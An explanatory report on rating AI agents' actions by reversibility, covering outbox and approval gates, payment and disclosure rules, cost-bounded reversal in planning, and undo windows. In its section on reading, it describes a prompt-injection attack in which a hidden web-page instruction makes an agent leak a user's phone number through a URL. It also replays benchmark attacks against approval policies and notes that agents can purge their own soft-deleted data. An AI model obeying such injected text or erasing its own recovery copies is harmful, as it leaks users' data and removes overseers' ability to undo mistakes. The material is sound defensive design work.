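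Brown and Patterson expect users to accept changes to their mailboxes if they get an explanation, since virus and spam filters already replace some messages with notices. That is plausible for a newsletter, but less so for a job offer that the user has read, accepted and told their family about. An apology compensates the user to some extent, but it doesn't put them back where they were before they read the offer.

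### How agent systems of 2026 draw the line

Engineers who build software around AI agents have returned to Gray's approach. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each tool call looks routine, but the message may reveal the key to people who should not have it.

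Under Cordon, the agent writes the note in a private copy of the workspace, and the message waits in an outbox. The software then checks the task as a whole, including which earlier results contributed to the message. If the check fails, the software discards both, and nobody else has seen them. If the check succeeds, it copies the note into the real workspace, provided that the files still match the list it made beforehand, and sends the message.

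Chen and colleagues promise database-style rollback only for local changes that pass through their software. Once a message has left the outbox, they write, "the runtime cannot physically undo the external world". The software can record what it sent, and someone can try to compensate for the message's effects. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the software doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed, which is the same precaution as Gray's numbered cash withdrawals.

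Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent caused it in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. They wrote the tasks around risks that appear only when several steps are considered together, which is what Cordon checks for. Its advantage would probably be smaller for other kinds of mistake. The experiment is evidence that an outbox can stop harmful actions before they reach anyone, but it is not evidence about repairing them afterwards.

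An outbox also can't help when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. An agent planning a trip has to know whether the hotel has confirmed the room before it buys a non-refundable train ticket, so it can't hold the booking request until the trip is settled. In Gray's travel agency example, the airline and the hotel likewise see each booking well before the customer's trip is final.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that sorts an agent's operations by how far the software can undo them. One of its four classes, "agent-reversible", lies between "reversible" and "irreversible" and covers operations for which the software can restore the agent's own state, "though the world may already have seen the effect". Saving changes to the Git history on the agent's own machine belongs in this class. The software can move the agent's branch back, but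 someone else with access to the repository may already have copied the changes.

Waghmare and Sufi rate the same operation R1, so a gate that relies on their rating has to predict that no outsider will see the change. L3M's class requires no such prediction because it applies whether or not anybody looks. For each operation in the class, Eisenach and colleagues require a mathematical proof that the undo restores the agent's earlier state and a statement of what outsiders may have observed. The disadvantage is that users can't tell from the label whether a particular save has been completely undone.

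L3M has no way to undo a push to a remote repository or a request to a website. It still lets agents do both without review if a person has approved the destinations in advance, on the grounds that this approval limits where the effects can go.

### Who can take back a payment

Both systems treat everything beyond their control the same way, whether it is a chat message or a bank transfer. For payments, this loses useful information, because laws and payment schemes specify in advance who can reverse a payment, on what grounds and until when.

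Suppose an agent buys a household a 400-euro annual membership at the wrong gym. The household's chance of getting the money back depends on how the agent paid. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (2015) covers direct debits, which the gym collects from the household's account, and bank transfers, which the household sends. For credit cards, the example below uses the US Fair Credit Billing Act.

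| How the agent paid | Who can reverse it | On what ground | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer direct debit in euros | The household, through its bank | No reason needed | Eight weeks after the money leaves the account |
| Bank transfer scheduled for a later date | The household, through its bank | No reason needed | The end of the business day before the agreed date |
| Bank transfer for immediate execution | The gym, by sending the money back | The gym's agreement | No fixed date |
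| Credit card in the United States | The card issuer, after investigating the household's complaint | A billing error, such as goods that never arrived | The household must write within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error |

An instant transfer falls in the third row. In Europe, the money reaches the gym within about ten seconds, so in practice the household has no time to change its mind. Its bank can ask for the money back, but unless there was fraud or a similar fault, the gym generally decides whether to return it. The card rules help less than they seem to, because choosing the wrong gym is not a billing error. The household would need a refund under the gym's own policy, or some other right under the card network's rules or consumer law.

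Each of these answers is available before the agent pays. A gate can use the payment method to determine whether the household can reverse the payment alone. It could also steer the agent towards a method with a longer right of reversal.

When rules make payments final, the gate can also determine before the call that the sender will need the receiver's cooperation to get the money back. Under Federal Reserve regulations, a payment on Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, becomes final no later than when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank's account. From then on, the sender has no right to take the payment back through the system. The receiver may still choose to return the money, but that is a new payment, which in Gray's terms is a compensating transaction.

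The rules in the table cover payments that the account holder authorised, and stronger protections apply to unauthorised payments. If an agent ignores its instructions and pays the wrong company, lawyers may disagree about whether the payment was authorised. The arguments of the tool call won't settle that question, so a cautious deployer would not count on the stronger protections.

The rules also reverse only the payment. A household that gets its 400 euros back through the bank may still have a contract with the gym, and the gym can still demand the fee. Whoever writes the permission rule has to say whether the agent must be able to undo the payment or the purchase.

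### Recalling an e-mail and withdrawing a package

For most actions that affect other people, no law or scheme defines who can reverse them, so it depends on who holds the copies.

Microsoft Outlook can recall an e-mail only if the recipient's mailbox belongs to the sender's organisation, because that organisation runs the server that holds the message. If an agent sends the wrong price list to a colleague, a recall may remove it, though the colleague may already have read it. If the agent makes the same tool call with a customer's address, the message goes to another company's server, and the sender can only ask the customer to delete it.

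Gmail's "undo send" works for any recipient because Gmail holds each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. Gray gave the same solution for cash dispensers, and Cordon gives it for chat messages. Undoing a send in Gmail reverses nothing in the outside world, because the message has not yet left Gmail.

The gate can start by checking whether a message's address is internal, but that isn't enough to rate the message, because an internal address may forward mail to somebody outside. Brown and Patterson met a similar problem with mail arriving at their server. Because of aliases and mailing lists, their software could not determine from a message which user would receive it.

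The removal policy of npm, a registry where programmers publish JavaScript packages for others to install or build on, is a clearer example of a rule that depends on what strangers do. An author can remove a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package on the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. Removing a package doesn't delete the copies that people have already installed.

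Suppose an agent publishes an npm package containing an embarrassing mistake on Monday morning. If nobody uses it, the author can remove it on Tuesday. If, on Monday afternoon, a stranger publishes a package that depends on it, the author loses that right. At any moment, npm's rule determines whether the author can remove the package, and the author can check. But when the agent is about to publish, it isn't yet settled whether removal will be possible on Tuesday. The European direct debit avoids this problem because its eight-week refund period runs regardless of what the gym does.

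A permission rule involves much less guesswork if it rates actions by what the principal is entitled to rather than by what other people would probably agree to. Under such a rule, a hotel room with free cancellation until six o'clock on Thursday is compensable until then, and the agent can confirm this by reading the terms before it books. A non-refundable room falls into Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, in which recovery needs a human or an outside process, even if the manager usually makes exceptions.

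This policy will stop some actions that would have been easy to reverse. Most colleagues will accept a meeting being moved back, though nobody can oblige them to, and an office assistant that asked permission for every calendar change would be tiresome. A deployer who wants the agent to go ahead in such cases is relying on a forecast of how other people will behave. The deployer can base the forecast on past experience, such as how often colleagues have accepted a corrected invitation, but someone still has to decide how likely a successful reversal must be before the agent acts.

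## Information that has been disclosed

Once an agent has disclosed information, even a recipient who wants to help can't put things back roughly as they were, the way a hotel manager can by agreeing to cancel a non-refundable booking. Suppose an agent at a small company means to email a customer a price list but attaches the staff salaries instead. The customer deletes the message within a minute and promises never to mention it. No copy remains outside the company, but the customer still knows what everyone earns.

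Disclosure to an agent is easier to undo than disclosure to a person. If an agent opens a salary file by mistake, its operator can delete the contents from its context before it acts on them, but nobody can delete them from the memory of a customer who has read the file.

### Three things a reversal can achieve

People who talk about reversing a disclosure may have any of three outcomes in mind.

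| Outcome | Example | What the principal gets back | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy no longer exists | The customer deletes the salary list | Some assurance that nobody else will read that copy | What the customer remembers, and any copy they made first |
| The information is useless | The company changes a password that the agent posted publicly | Control of the account | Anything a reader did before the change |
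| Nobody may use the information | Court rules oblige the other side in a lawsuit to return a confidential memo | The right to keep the memo out of evidence | The other side's knowledge of what the memo said |

Changing a leaked password works unusually well as a remedy, because the old password is useless once the account stops accepting it. Whether the change counts as a reversal depends on which state must be restored. The leak is permanent if the required state is that no stranger knows the password. If it is enough that no stranger can open the account, an administrator can restore that state in a minute, although they should check the access log for visits between the leak and the change.

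Waghmare and Sufi in effect choose the first of these. On their scale, a deployer who documents a way to recover can lower the rating of some actions, but not of a disclosure. That is a sensible default for passwords, since the gate can't determine in advance whether somebody will use the password before it changes.

Most information can't be cancelled like this. A clinic can't change a patient's diagnosis to make the leaked one out of date. Some information expires on its own. If an agent leaks a company's quarterly results the evening before their publication, the results would have become public in the morning anyway, but a trader may have bought shares overnight.

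### What the law can restore

In the US, confidential communications between lawyer and client are privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit normally can't demand them or use them as evidence. Disclosing a document can waive the privilege, and courts have had to decide what happens when someone discloses one by mistake. The two sides may exchange millions of electronic documents and include some privileged ones by mistake, and an agent that sorted the documents could do the same.

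Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a disclosure in a federal proceeding, or to a federal agency, does not waive the privilege if three conditions hold:

- The disclosure was inadvertent.
- The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it.
- The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a recipient who has been notified of the sender's claim to promptly return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies. The recipient must not use or disclose the contents until the claim is resolved, and must take reasonable steps to get the document back if they have already passed it on.

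Together, these rules can restore the sender's legal position almost completely, but they can't make the other side forget what it read. If the memo reveals that the client would settle for two million dollars, the opposing lawyers can return it and never mention it in court, but they will find it hard to negotiate as if they had never read it.

The protection is also hard to predict, because a judge decides afterwards whether the precautions were reasonable. According to the federal court's 2012 opinion in *U.S. Home Corporation v. Settlers Crossing*, Judge Connelly had earlier found that the plaintiffs waived protection for all but one of the disputed documents, partly because they had not taken all reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

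Exempting an agent's actions from review because they are reversible can make them irreversible. Suppose a law firm lets an agent send documents without review because Rule 502 makes mistakes recoverable. Without that review, the firm may not meet the rule's condition about precautions, and the mistakes would then not be recoverable. Under the official note to the rule, a court may accept automated screening as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances.

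A court order removes much of this uncertainty. Under the same rule, a federal judge can order that disclosures connected with a case do not waive the privilege, however careless the sender was. The order also binds courts and parties in other cases, whereas a private agreement binds only the parties who made it. With such an order, a gate can determine the legal effect of a mistaken disclosure before the agent sends anything.

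Under Article 19 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), an organisation that erases someone's personal data at that person's request must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients were. For example, if a gym's agent has sent a member's health questionnaire to an insurance partner and the member later has the gym erase it, the gym must notify the insurer.

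The notice lets the insurer act but doesn't delete anything. The insurer must decide whether the regulation obliges it to erase its copy, and it may have a legal reason to keep the data. The regulation also doesn't cover individuals who use data for purely personal purposes, such as a neighbour who heard about the questionnaire. The main value of Article 19 for a permission rule is that it requires an organisation to know where the data went, which it can't do if its agent keeps no record of recipients.

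### Intended delivery and incidental notification

Waghmare and Sufi rate intended delivery to outsiders as R4, but under their convention an incidental notification doesn't affect the rating of the change that triggered it. Without a convention like this, a great deal of office work would count as irreversible, because shared calendars, folders and task lists send notifications constantly. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two "requires clearer operational guidance", and they don't test it on two difficult cases, a calendar invitation and a commit (a saved set of code changes) in a public repository.

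Suppose an agent invites a customer to a meeting titled "Renewal: offer 12% if they push back". The invitation is meant to tell the customer the time, so it counts as intended delivery, which is R4. But the harmful part is the title, which nobody meant to deliver. If the agent cancels the meeting, the customer receives a second email and still has the first.

Moving a meeting is harder to classify. One possible test is whether the user would mind if nobody received the notification. They would, because people would turn up at the old time, so moving a meeting also counts as intended delivery. Under this test, the notification is incidental only for changes such as correcting a typo in the room's name, when the calendar program emails everyone anyway. The test gives clear answers, but it makes almost every useful calendar change R4 if any guests are outsiders.

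Who counts as an outsider depends on the agent's principal. If the agent acts for a company, the company's staff are insiders, but if it acts for one employee, that employee's colleagues are outsiders because the employee does not control them. Sending a colleague an invitation is then a disclosure.

In Git, an ordinary commit stays on the developer's machine until a separate command, the push, copies it to a shared server. Some hosting services let an agent do both in one call. Publication is the purpose of the call for a maintainer releasing a correction, but it is incidental for a student who pushes homework to a public repository only as a backup. The convention would rate the maintainer's call R4 and the student's by whether a later commit can restore the files. The two calls may be identical, and the gate can't determine the purpose from either.

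The later commit also doesn't fully restore the project to its earlier state, because Git keeps the old version in the project's history. Anyone who looks there can still find a password that the student published and then removed. The student can rewrite the history but can't change the copies that other people have downloaded.

The convention is awkward to apply to R1 because R1's third condition requires that no outside party has seen the changed state. If receiving a notification counts as seeing the change, any action that notifies an outsider fails this condition, so the convention makes no difference. If it doesn't count, an action can qualify for R1 even though outsiders know about it.

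For both examples, a rule writer could ignore purpose and ask only whether the call places new content where an outsider can read it. A gate can check whether a repository is public and whether an address on the guest list is external, but not whether the owner will later make a private repository public, along with its whole history.

### Reading can disclose too

An agent can disclose information by reading as well as by writing, because opening a web page sends a request to somebody else's computer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades agents' actions by reversibility and consequence, lists reading as an action with no side effects and marks undoing it as not applicable. That is right for a file on the agent's own machine, but not for a web page.

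OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an agent can leak private data by opening a link. The website receives the full address the agent requested, and websites commonly log these addresses. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with the user's phone number. The attacker can then read the number in the site's log, whatever the requested page contains.

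A link may leak data without the agent opening it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes how chat programs such as Slack fetch a preview of any link that someone posts. If an attacker can get a chatbot to post an address containing private data, the preview sends the data out before anyone clicks. The message may have gone only to colleagues, and the preview is a side effect of posting it. A reviewer who applied the convention on incidental effects might rate the post by whether somebody can delete the message, although the data has already left. Willison notes that the software posting the message can switch previews off.

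Scanning outgoing text for secrets helps only partly because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a result can derive from a secret without containing its exact text. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check on whether a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If it would, OpenAI's software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

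Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a simpler check, the session guard. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the guard assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the deployer has put all of the call's destinations on an approved list. A call's class therefore depends on what the agent has already read as well as on the call's name and arguments, so the same web page request can be R0 at the start of a session and R4 ten minutes later.

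### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to records of 2,158 completed agent runs to measure what it would have caught and how often it would have interrupted. All the runs were by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey prompt injections, and 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which tests customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An attacker had planted instructions in 949 of the AgentDojo runs. The other 1,209 runs across both benchmarks were benign.

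The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to one action, either because the benchmark marked the attacker's destination or because only one action fitted. They then counted how many of these 29 actions each policy would have held for approval, and how many approvals it would have requested in the benign runs. The last column of the table covers the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally completed its task.

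| Policy | Attack actions held for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule: let the agent read, ask about changes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |
| Rate every web visit R4 | 29 | 1,911 | 118 |

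The guard would have held all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the read/write rule, but with nine more requests. All 11 extra cases depend on counting a web visit as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard held only 18. So the result supports checking what information an agent sends out when it reads, rather than the five-level scale as a whole.

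The guard made nine more requests than the read/write rule across 1,209 runs, an increase of 0.47 per cent, but that figure understates the increase in the tasks where the guard helps. Both policies made 1,819 requests in the 1,112 customer service runs and did not differ in any of them. All 11 extra attack actions came from AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. In the 21 benign runs of those tasks, the guard raised the number of requests from 34 to 47, or by more than a third. It made four fewer requests than the read/write rule in a set of office tasks, which brings the net difference to nine.

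The table also shows that neither policy leaves the agent much independence, since only about 15 per cent of the successful benign runs would have finished without a request. Better backups would barely have helped. In another version of the replay, Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the software saved a private copy before the agent added text to certain files, and this removed only one request from the benign runs.

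The replay has several limits. The benchmarks use their own tools, so Waghmare and Sufi had to decide how each of 106 tool names fitted their scheme, and their count of attack actions depends on those decisions. The 29 actions are a selection from the 47 successful attacks. The records come from a single model that is now well over a year old, and a newer one might fall for different attacks. Nobody ran an agent with the guard on, so the count does not reflect how a refusal would have changed what the agent did next. Holding an action also does not guarantee that it is prevented, since the user might have approved it.

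### Whether every disclosure should count as irreversible

Published schemes disagree about how to rate a disclosure. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as irreversible if the software that runs the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own, and gives sending an email and posting to a public channel as examples. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates external communication "hard to reverse" and moving funds one step worse, as irreversible. On recoverability alone, that order looks wrong, because a bank that receives a mistaken transfer can send the same amount back, but a customer can't give back what they have read. The order makes more sense as a judgement about consequences, which the scale also includes.

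Almost every useful action outside an agent's own machine discloses something. Booking a room gives the hotel a name and dates, a web search shows the search company what the user wants to know, and any request to a website reveals that somebody made it. A rule that every disclosure is irreversible is true and leaves little to interpret, but if all these actions need approval, it is nearly as unhelpful as a rule that counts the passing of time as a loss. Under the session guard, with no approved destinations, an agent comparing prices on thirty websites would probably have to ask for approval at almost every site after the first.

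Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, base restrictions on who may read the information, which avoids the problem of deciding whether anyone can take it back. Their software controls an agent that uses a web browser. Website operators label parts of their pages, so that a saved payment card, for instance, is readable only by the user and the shop. The software replaces the card number with a placeholder, which the agent can use to fill in the shop's payment form without seeing the number. If the agent reads the number itself, it needs the user's approval to send anything to a site outside the card's list of readers. The session guard, by contrast, reacts to any reading.

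Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. With five models, the software blocked every attack and completed 67 to 86 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The websites came with complete labels, which real ones lack. On a site that the user trusts, the software treats unlabelled content as public, so a private message that the operator forgot to label would get no protection.

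A deployer without such labels can write a shorter version by hand. It might allow a travel agent to give a hotel the guest's name, dates and payment details, but not a passport scan. These disclosures are still irreversible, but the principal has accepted them in advance, and a gate can check the recipient and the type of information before the call.

A list of authorised readers doesn't help when the agent sends the right kind of information to the right person but gets it wrong. If an agent quotes a regular customer 90 euros for something that costs 900, the list won't stop it, because the customer is entitled to a quotation. To catch that mistake, somebody has to read the message before it goes out. The financial services scale rates a draft prepared for a person as fully reversible, so the agent can write any number of quotations if a person reads and sends them. The deployer then has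 to decide whether the quotations are worth that person's time.

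## Setting limits on the cost and delay of reversal

Suppose an agent deletes a wholesaler's customer database, and the only other record is a storeroom of paper invoices. A firm could scan them and rebuild the database in about three months for 9,000 euros. The deletion can therefore be undone, in the sense that a sequence of steps leads back to the earlier state. The planning definition that Faber and colleagues use does not limit the length of that sequence, so a gate that only checked whether an action can be undone would treat this deletion the same as renaming a file.

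Waghmare and Sufi partly deal with this by requiring that an R2 action have a "bounded, knowable cost", but a cost of 9,000 euros meets that requirement. If the deployer lets an agent draw on a pre-approved budget for such actions, the gate needs the size of the budget as an input. It also needs the time the undo may take, for which the scale has only an optional field.

### Some way back, or a guaranteed way back

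Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, attach a cost to reversal. They work on planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes and the agent sees which one occurred. A fixed undo sequence may not suit every outcome, so the agent instead needs a policy, which tells it what to do in each state. They build on two notions that Med and colleagues introduced in 2024:

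- **Weak reversal.** After every possible outcome of the action, at least one route leads back to the earlier state. Whether the agent completes that route may depend on luck.
- **Strong reversal.** The policy can end only in the earlier state, and can still get there from every state it passes through. This guarantees a return if the world is "fair", which means that an agent that keeps repeating a step will eventually see each of its possible outcomes.

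Canonaco and colleagues give every step a positive cost and add up the costs along each route. For weak reversal, they find the lowest-cost route back from each outcome of the action and define the best-case cost as the highest of these costs. For strong reversal, they calculate the worst-case cost in the same way, but use the highest-cost route that the policy might follow from each outcome. An action is weakly or strongly reversible within a recovery budget *k* if some policy keeps the corresponding cost at or below *k*.

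The best-case cost is based on optimistic assumptions about the recovery only. It is the highest figure across outcomes, so it still covers cases where the action itself turns out badly.

The example is an agent that shops online. It searches for an item, adds it to the cart and places the order. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the item becomes unavailable before the agent can add it to the cart, the agent has to search again.

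Adding to the cart is easy to undo. If it worked, the agent removes the item, and if it failed, the agent repeats the search. Both cost 1 and always succeed in the example, so the action is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. Undoing an order means getting back to a cart with the item in it:

| State of the order | Cheapest way back to the full cart | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
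| Shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 |

The best-case cost of undoing an order is therefore 12. The worst-case cost has no limit, because the last step can fail and each failure adds another search and another attempt. Undoing a shipped order after *n* failures costs 12 + 2*n*. Fairness guarantees that the agent will eventually succeed, but not within any fixed number of attempts.

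Canonaco and colleagues suggest that the agent could add items to the cart alone but might need approval before ordering. In general, they would treat an action as less consequential if it has a small strong budget, and send it to a person if it is only weakly reversible or has no acceptable strong budget. A small weak budget shows only that recovery within that budget is possible.

Whether the cost of reversing the order has a limit depends on which state the agent must restore. Most customers who change their minds want their money back and don't care whether the item is in the cart again. In the example, cancelling or returning the item never fails, so the agent can always get back to having no order at a cost of 10 or less. If it must also restore the cart, the worst-case cost has no limit.

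Judging reversibility by the worst case can also be too strict. Suppose adding the item to the cart works nine times out of ten. The cost of undoing a shipped order then exceeds 20 only if the agent fails five times in a row, a 1 in 100,000 chance. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate average costs because their planning models contain no probabilities.

### How the budget changes with the way costs are counted

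Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, which include stacking blocks and driving on roads where tyres may burst. The table shows their results when every step cost 1.

| Finding | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed return at a limited cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed return, but the policy found has no cost limit | 506 |
| Some route back, but no guaranteed return established | 11 |
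| Irreversible from every starting state | 158 |
| Undecided | 813 |

The proportions are weak evidence about other kinds of action, since 504 of the 506 actions in the second row come from a single problem about air travel. The search also covered only undo routes that involve no facts beyond those in the action's preconditions. A lower-cost route, or one with a cost limit, might exist outside that restriction, so the reported budgets are upper bounds.

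For 693 of the actions, no single policy can guarantee a return to every possible starting state, however large the budget. These actions change a fact that is not among their own preconditions, as overwriting a file without a saved copy does.

Canonaco and colleagues then counted costs in two other ways. The first made a step cost more if it involved more facts, and the second also made it cost more if it had several possible outcomes. No action changed category, but the average weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 with the first and 19.6 with the second. They also ran a quick test that rejects an action if it certainly can't be undone within a given budget. With a budget of 10, the test rejected 64 of 1,178 actions when every step cost 1, and 704 when the cost depended on both facts and outcomes.

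The results show that larger prices produce larger budgets, as expected, so a budget of 10 has no meaning until someone has set the price of a step. If an agent books a supplier's delivery for the wrong day, undoing the mistake may cost a 15-euro change fee, or the fee plus an hour of the bookkeeper's time on the phone. A deployer who sets a 20-euro limit without settling whether to count the bookkeeper's time has not yet decided whether the agent may make the booking.

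### The chance of getting back within a given time

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility within *K* steps in *There Is No Turning Back*. It is the highest probability, over all the ways the agent could behave afterwards, that the agent returns within *K* steps to the state it was in before the action. Without the time limit, they call an action reversible if this probability is 1, irreversible if it is 0, and reversible to a degree if it is in between.

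This measure gives a more useful answer for the shipped order. If adding to the cart works nine times out of ten, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of restoring the cart within three steps, 99 per cent within five and 99.9 per cent within seven. So an agent can almost always undo an action within five steps even if the worst case has no limit on the number of steps. A rule based on this measure needs both a time limit and a probability.

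The probability is hard to calculate directly, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a classifier on pairs of observations from the agent's past experience to guess which came first. If the classifier is very confident about the order, the change between the two observations is probably hard to reverse, as with an intact cup and a broken one. Someone must still choose the confidence threshold. They say it depends on the task, and that work involving human safety might call for no tolerance of irreversibility.

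Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, object that this method can't detect when an agent is already stuck. If a robot knocks an object onto the floor beyond its reach, the object lies still and every later observation looks the same, so the order of the observations reveals nothing, just as it would if the object were resting safely on the table. They instead use a simulator, where their software saves the exact state, tries recovery routines, and then restores the state. The dataset records a "recovery horizon", the fewest steps a recovery policy needs to return to the task's usual starting conditions, and leaves it undefined where no return is possible.

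In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. They then put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but this was now reversible because the arm could always recover them.

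Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility more simply. Each time the agent acts, their software records the state and a deadline *K* steps later. If the agent returns to that state before the deadline, the action scores 1, and otherwise 0. The estimate is a running average of these scores. The best deadline was two steps in a game where the agent walks along a cliff and zero in one where it drives a taxi.

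This estimate measures how often the agent went back, which may differ from how often it could have. An office using the same method for deleted files would count how many files staff restored within a week. Nobody wants most deleted files back, so the estimate would be low even if the backups were perfect.

Penalising actions with low reversibility estimates made the agents slightly worse than ordinary learning, by 6.9 per cent in the cliff game and 2 per cent in the taxi game. Undoing bad moves worked much better. When the software could put the agent back where it had been, falls from the cliff dropped from 2.2 per game to 0.004. These are very small games, and the method assumes the software can always restore the previous state. Outside a game, somebody has to provide that ability and decide how long to keep it.

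### How long the undo stays available

A cloud service's recycle bin does the same job as the shelf below the table. When a user deletes a file under "soft delete", the service hides the file but keeps the data, and destroys it only when a set period ends. Until then, the user can bring the file back. The periods vary widely:

| Service | What the user deletes | Undo window |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services' key management service | An encryption key | 7 to 30 days, chosen by the customer; 30 by default |
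| Microsoft's Azure Key Vault | Stored keys and passwords | 7 to 90 days; 90 by default |
| Google Cloud Storage | Files | 7 days by default; up to 90 |
| npm | A published package | 72 hours if no other package depends on it; stricter conditions afterwards |

Losing an encryption key is especially serious because nobody can then read the data encrypted with it, even if every file is intact.

With a window like this, the agent's call to delete a file only hides it, and a timer destroys it a week later. A gate that checks tool calls will correctly rate the deletion as restorable on Monday, but it has no call to check the following Monday, when the deletion becomes permanent. If the deployer wants someone to consider the permanent loss, the software has to send a reminder before the window closes.

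Users can also change the length of the undo window. A Google Cloud Storage customer can turn off soft delete, and an Azure Key Vault user with the right permission can purge a deleted key before its retention period ends, unless the customer has turned on purge protection. An agent that can do either of these things can make its own deletions irreversible. The gate should therefore treat a call that shortens an undo window at least as strictly as a permanent deletion. Waghmare and Sufi require a deployer who relies on saved copies to declare how long the system keeps them, but they didn't test what happens when that period expires.

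Some undo windows end with an event. *CoAgent* (2026) describes software for several agents that work at once and may interfere with one another. Each tool has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, the software copies the database's structure and rows. It erases the copy when the agent's session commits, because a commit means that nobody will undo anything further. The copy lasts long enough to handle the conflicts the system is meant for, which arise while the agents are working. It wouldn't help a manager who finds the next morning that an agent deleted the wrong database.

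### Whether anyone notices in time

An undo window is useful only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. Suppose people notice an agent's mistakes after 10 days on average, and a mistake nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to be noticed on any given day. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of mistakes that people notice within *w* days is 1 − e^(−*w*/10). That share is about 50 per cent for a 7-day window and about 95 per cent for a 30-day window.

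The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other averages.

| Average time to notice | 3-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 78% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 10 days | 26% | 50% | 95% |
| 30 days | 10% | 21% | 63% |

A 7-day window therefore protects a document almost completely if its owner opens it every day, but poorly if people open it about once a month. If people notice mistakes after 10 days on average and restoration takes two days, which must also fall inside the window, a 7-day window allows only 39 per cent of mistakes to be undone.

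Even the average wait doesn't determine what share of mistakes people find in time, since they often discover mistakes on particular dates. Suppose a bookkeeper checks all invoices on the last day of a 30-day month, and an agent is equally likely to make a mistake on any day. The average wait is about 15 days. With a 7-day window, the bookkeeper finds 23 per cent of the mistakes in time, compared with 37 per cent under the exponential formula with the same average. With a 30-day window, the bookkeeper finds all of them, compared with 86 per cent under the formula.

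A deployer can estimate detection times from past incidents, but the records cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the average will be too short. Setting the detection time with a scheduled check is more reliable. If the owner of a folder reviews a list of deleted files every Friday and the service keeps them for 14 days, every deletion gets a review with at least a week left to reverse it. A rule that specifies only how long an action stays reversible does not ensure that anyone will detect a mistake in time.

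### Harm before the undo, and actions that wait

Even an easy reversal within the time limit can come too late to prevent damage, as with the shop whose website was offline for an afternoon. The loss grows with the delay. Suppose an agent at a dental practice marks Monday as closed in the online booking system. The receptionist can reopen the day in seconds, but if four patients an hour would normally have booked and nobody notices for five hours, about 20 patients will have tried to book and failed.

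The recovery budget leaves this loss out, because Canonaco and colleagues count only the cost of the steps that lead back. Reopening Monday might have a cost of 1 on their measure whether it happens after five minutes or five days. Zhai and colleagues' scheme also leaves out lost time. That makes sense after a mistake, when the time is already lost, but a gate decides before the agent acts, when it can still prevent the loss of those five hours.

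Waghmare and Sufi address part of the problem by placing changes to access and availability in R3, even if they are quick to undo. Under that rule, an agent would have to ask before revoking a nurse's access to patient records, although an administrator could restore it in a minute. They acknowledge that R3 therefore combines recovery that needs a human with effects on access or availability. The dental practice's closure would also fall outside the category if a reviewer saw it as an ordinary calendar edit.

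An action does no harm while its effect is delayed. Chen and colleagues' outbox holds an agent's messages until the software has checked the whole task. *CoAgent* treats e-mails and payments as impossible to undo, so its software refuses those calls until every agent ranked ahead of the caller has committed. Both systems leave more time to reverse a decision before it has an effect that can't be reversed.

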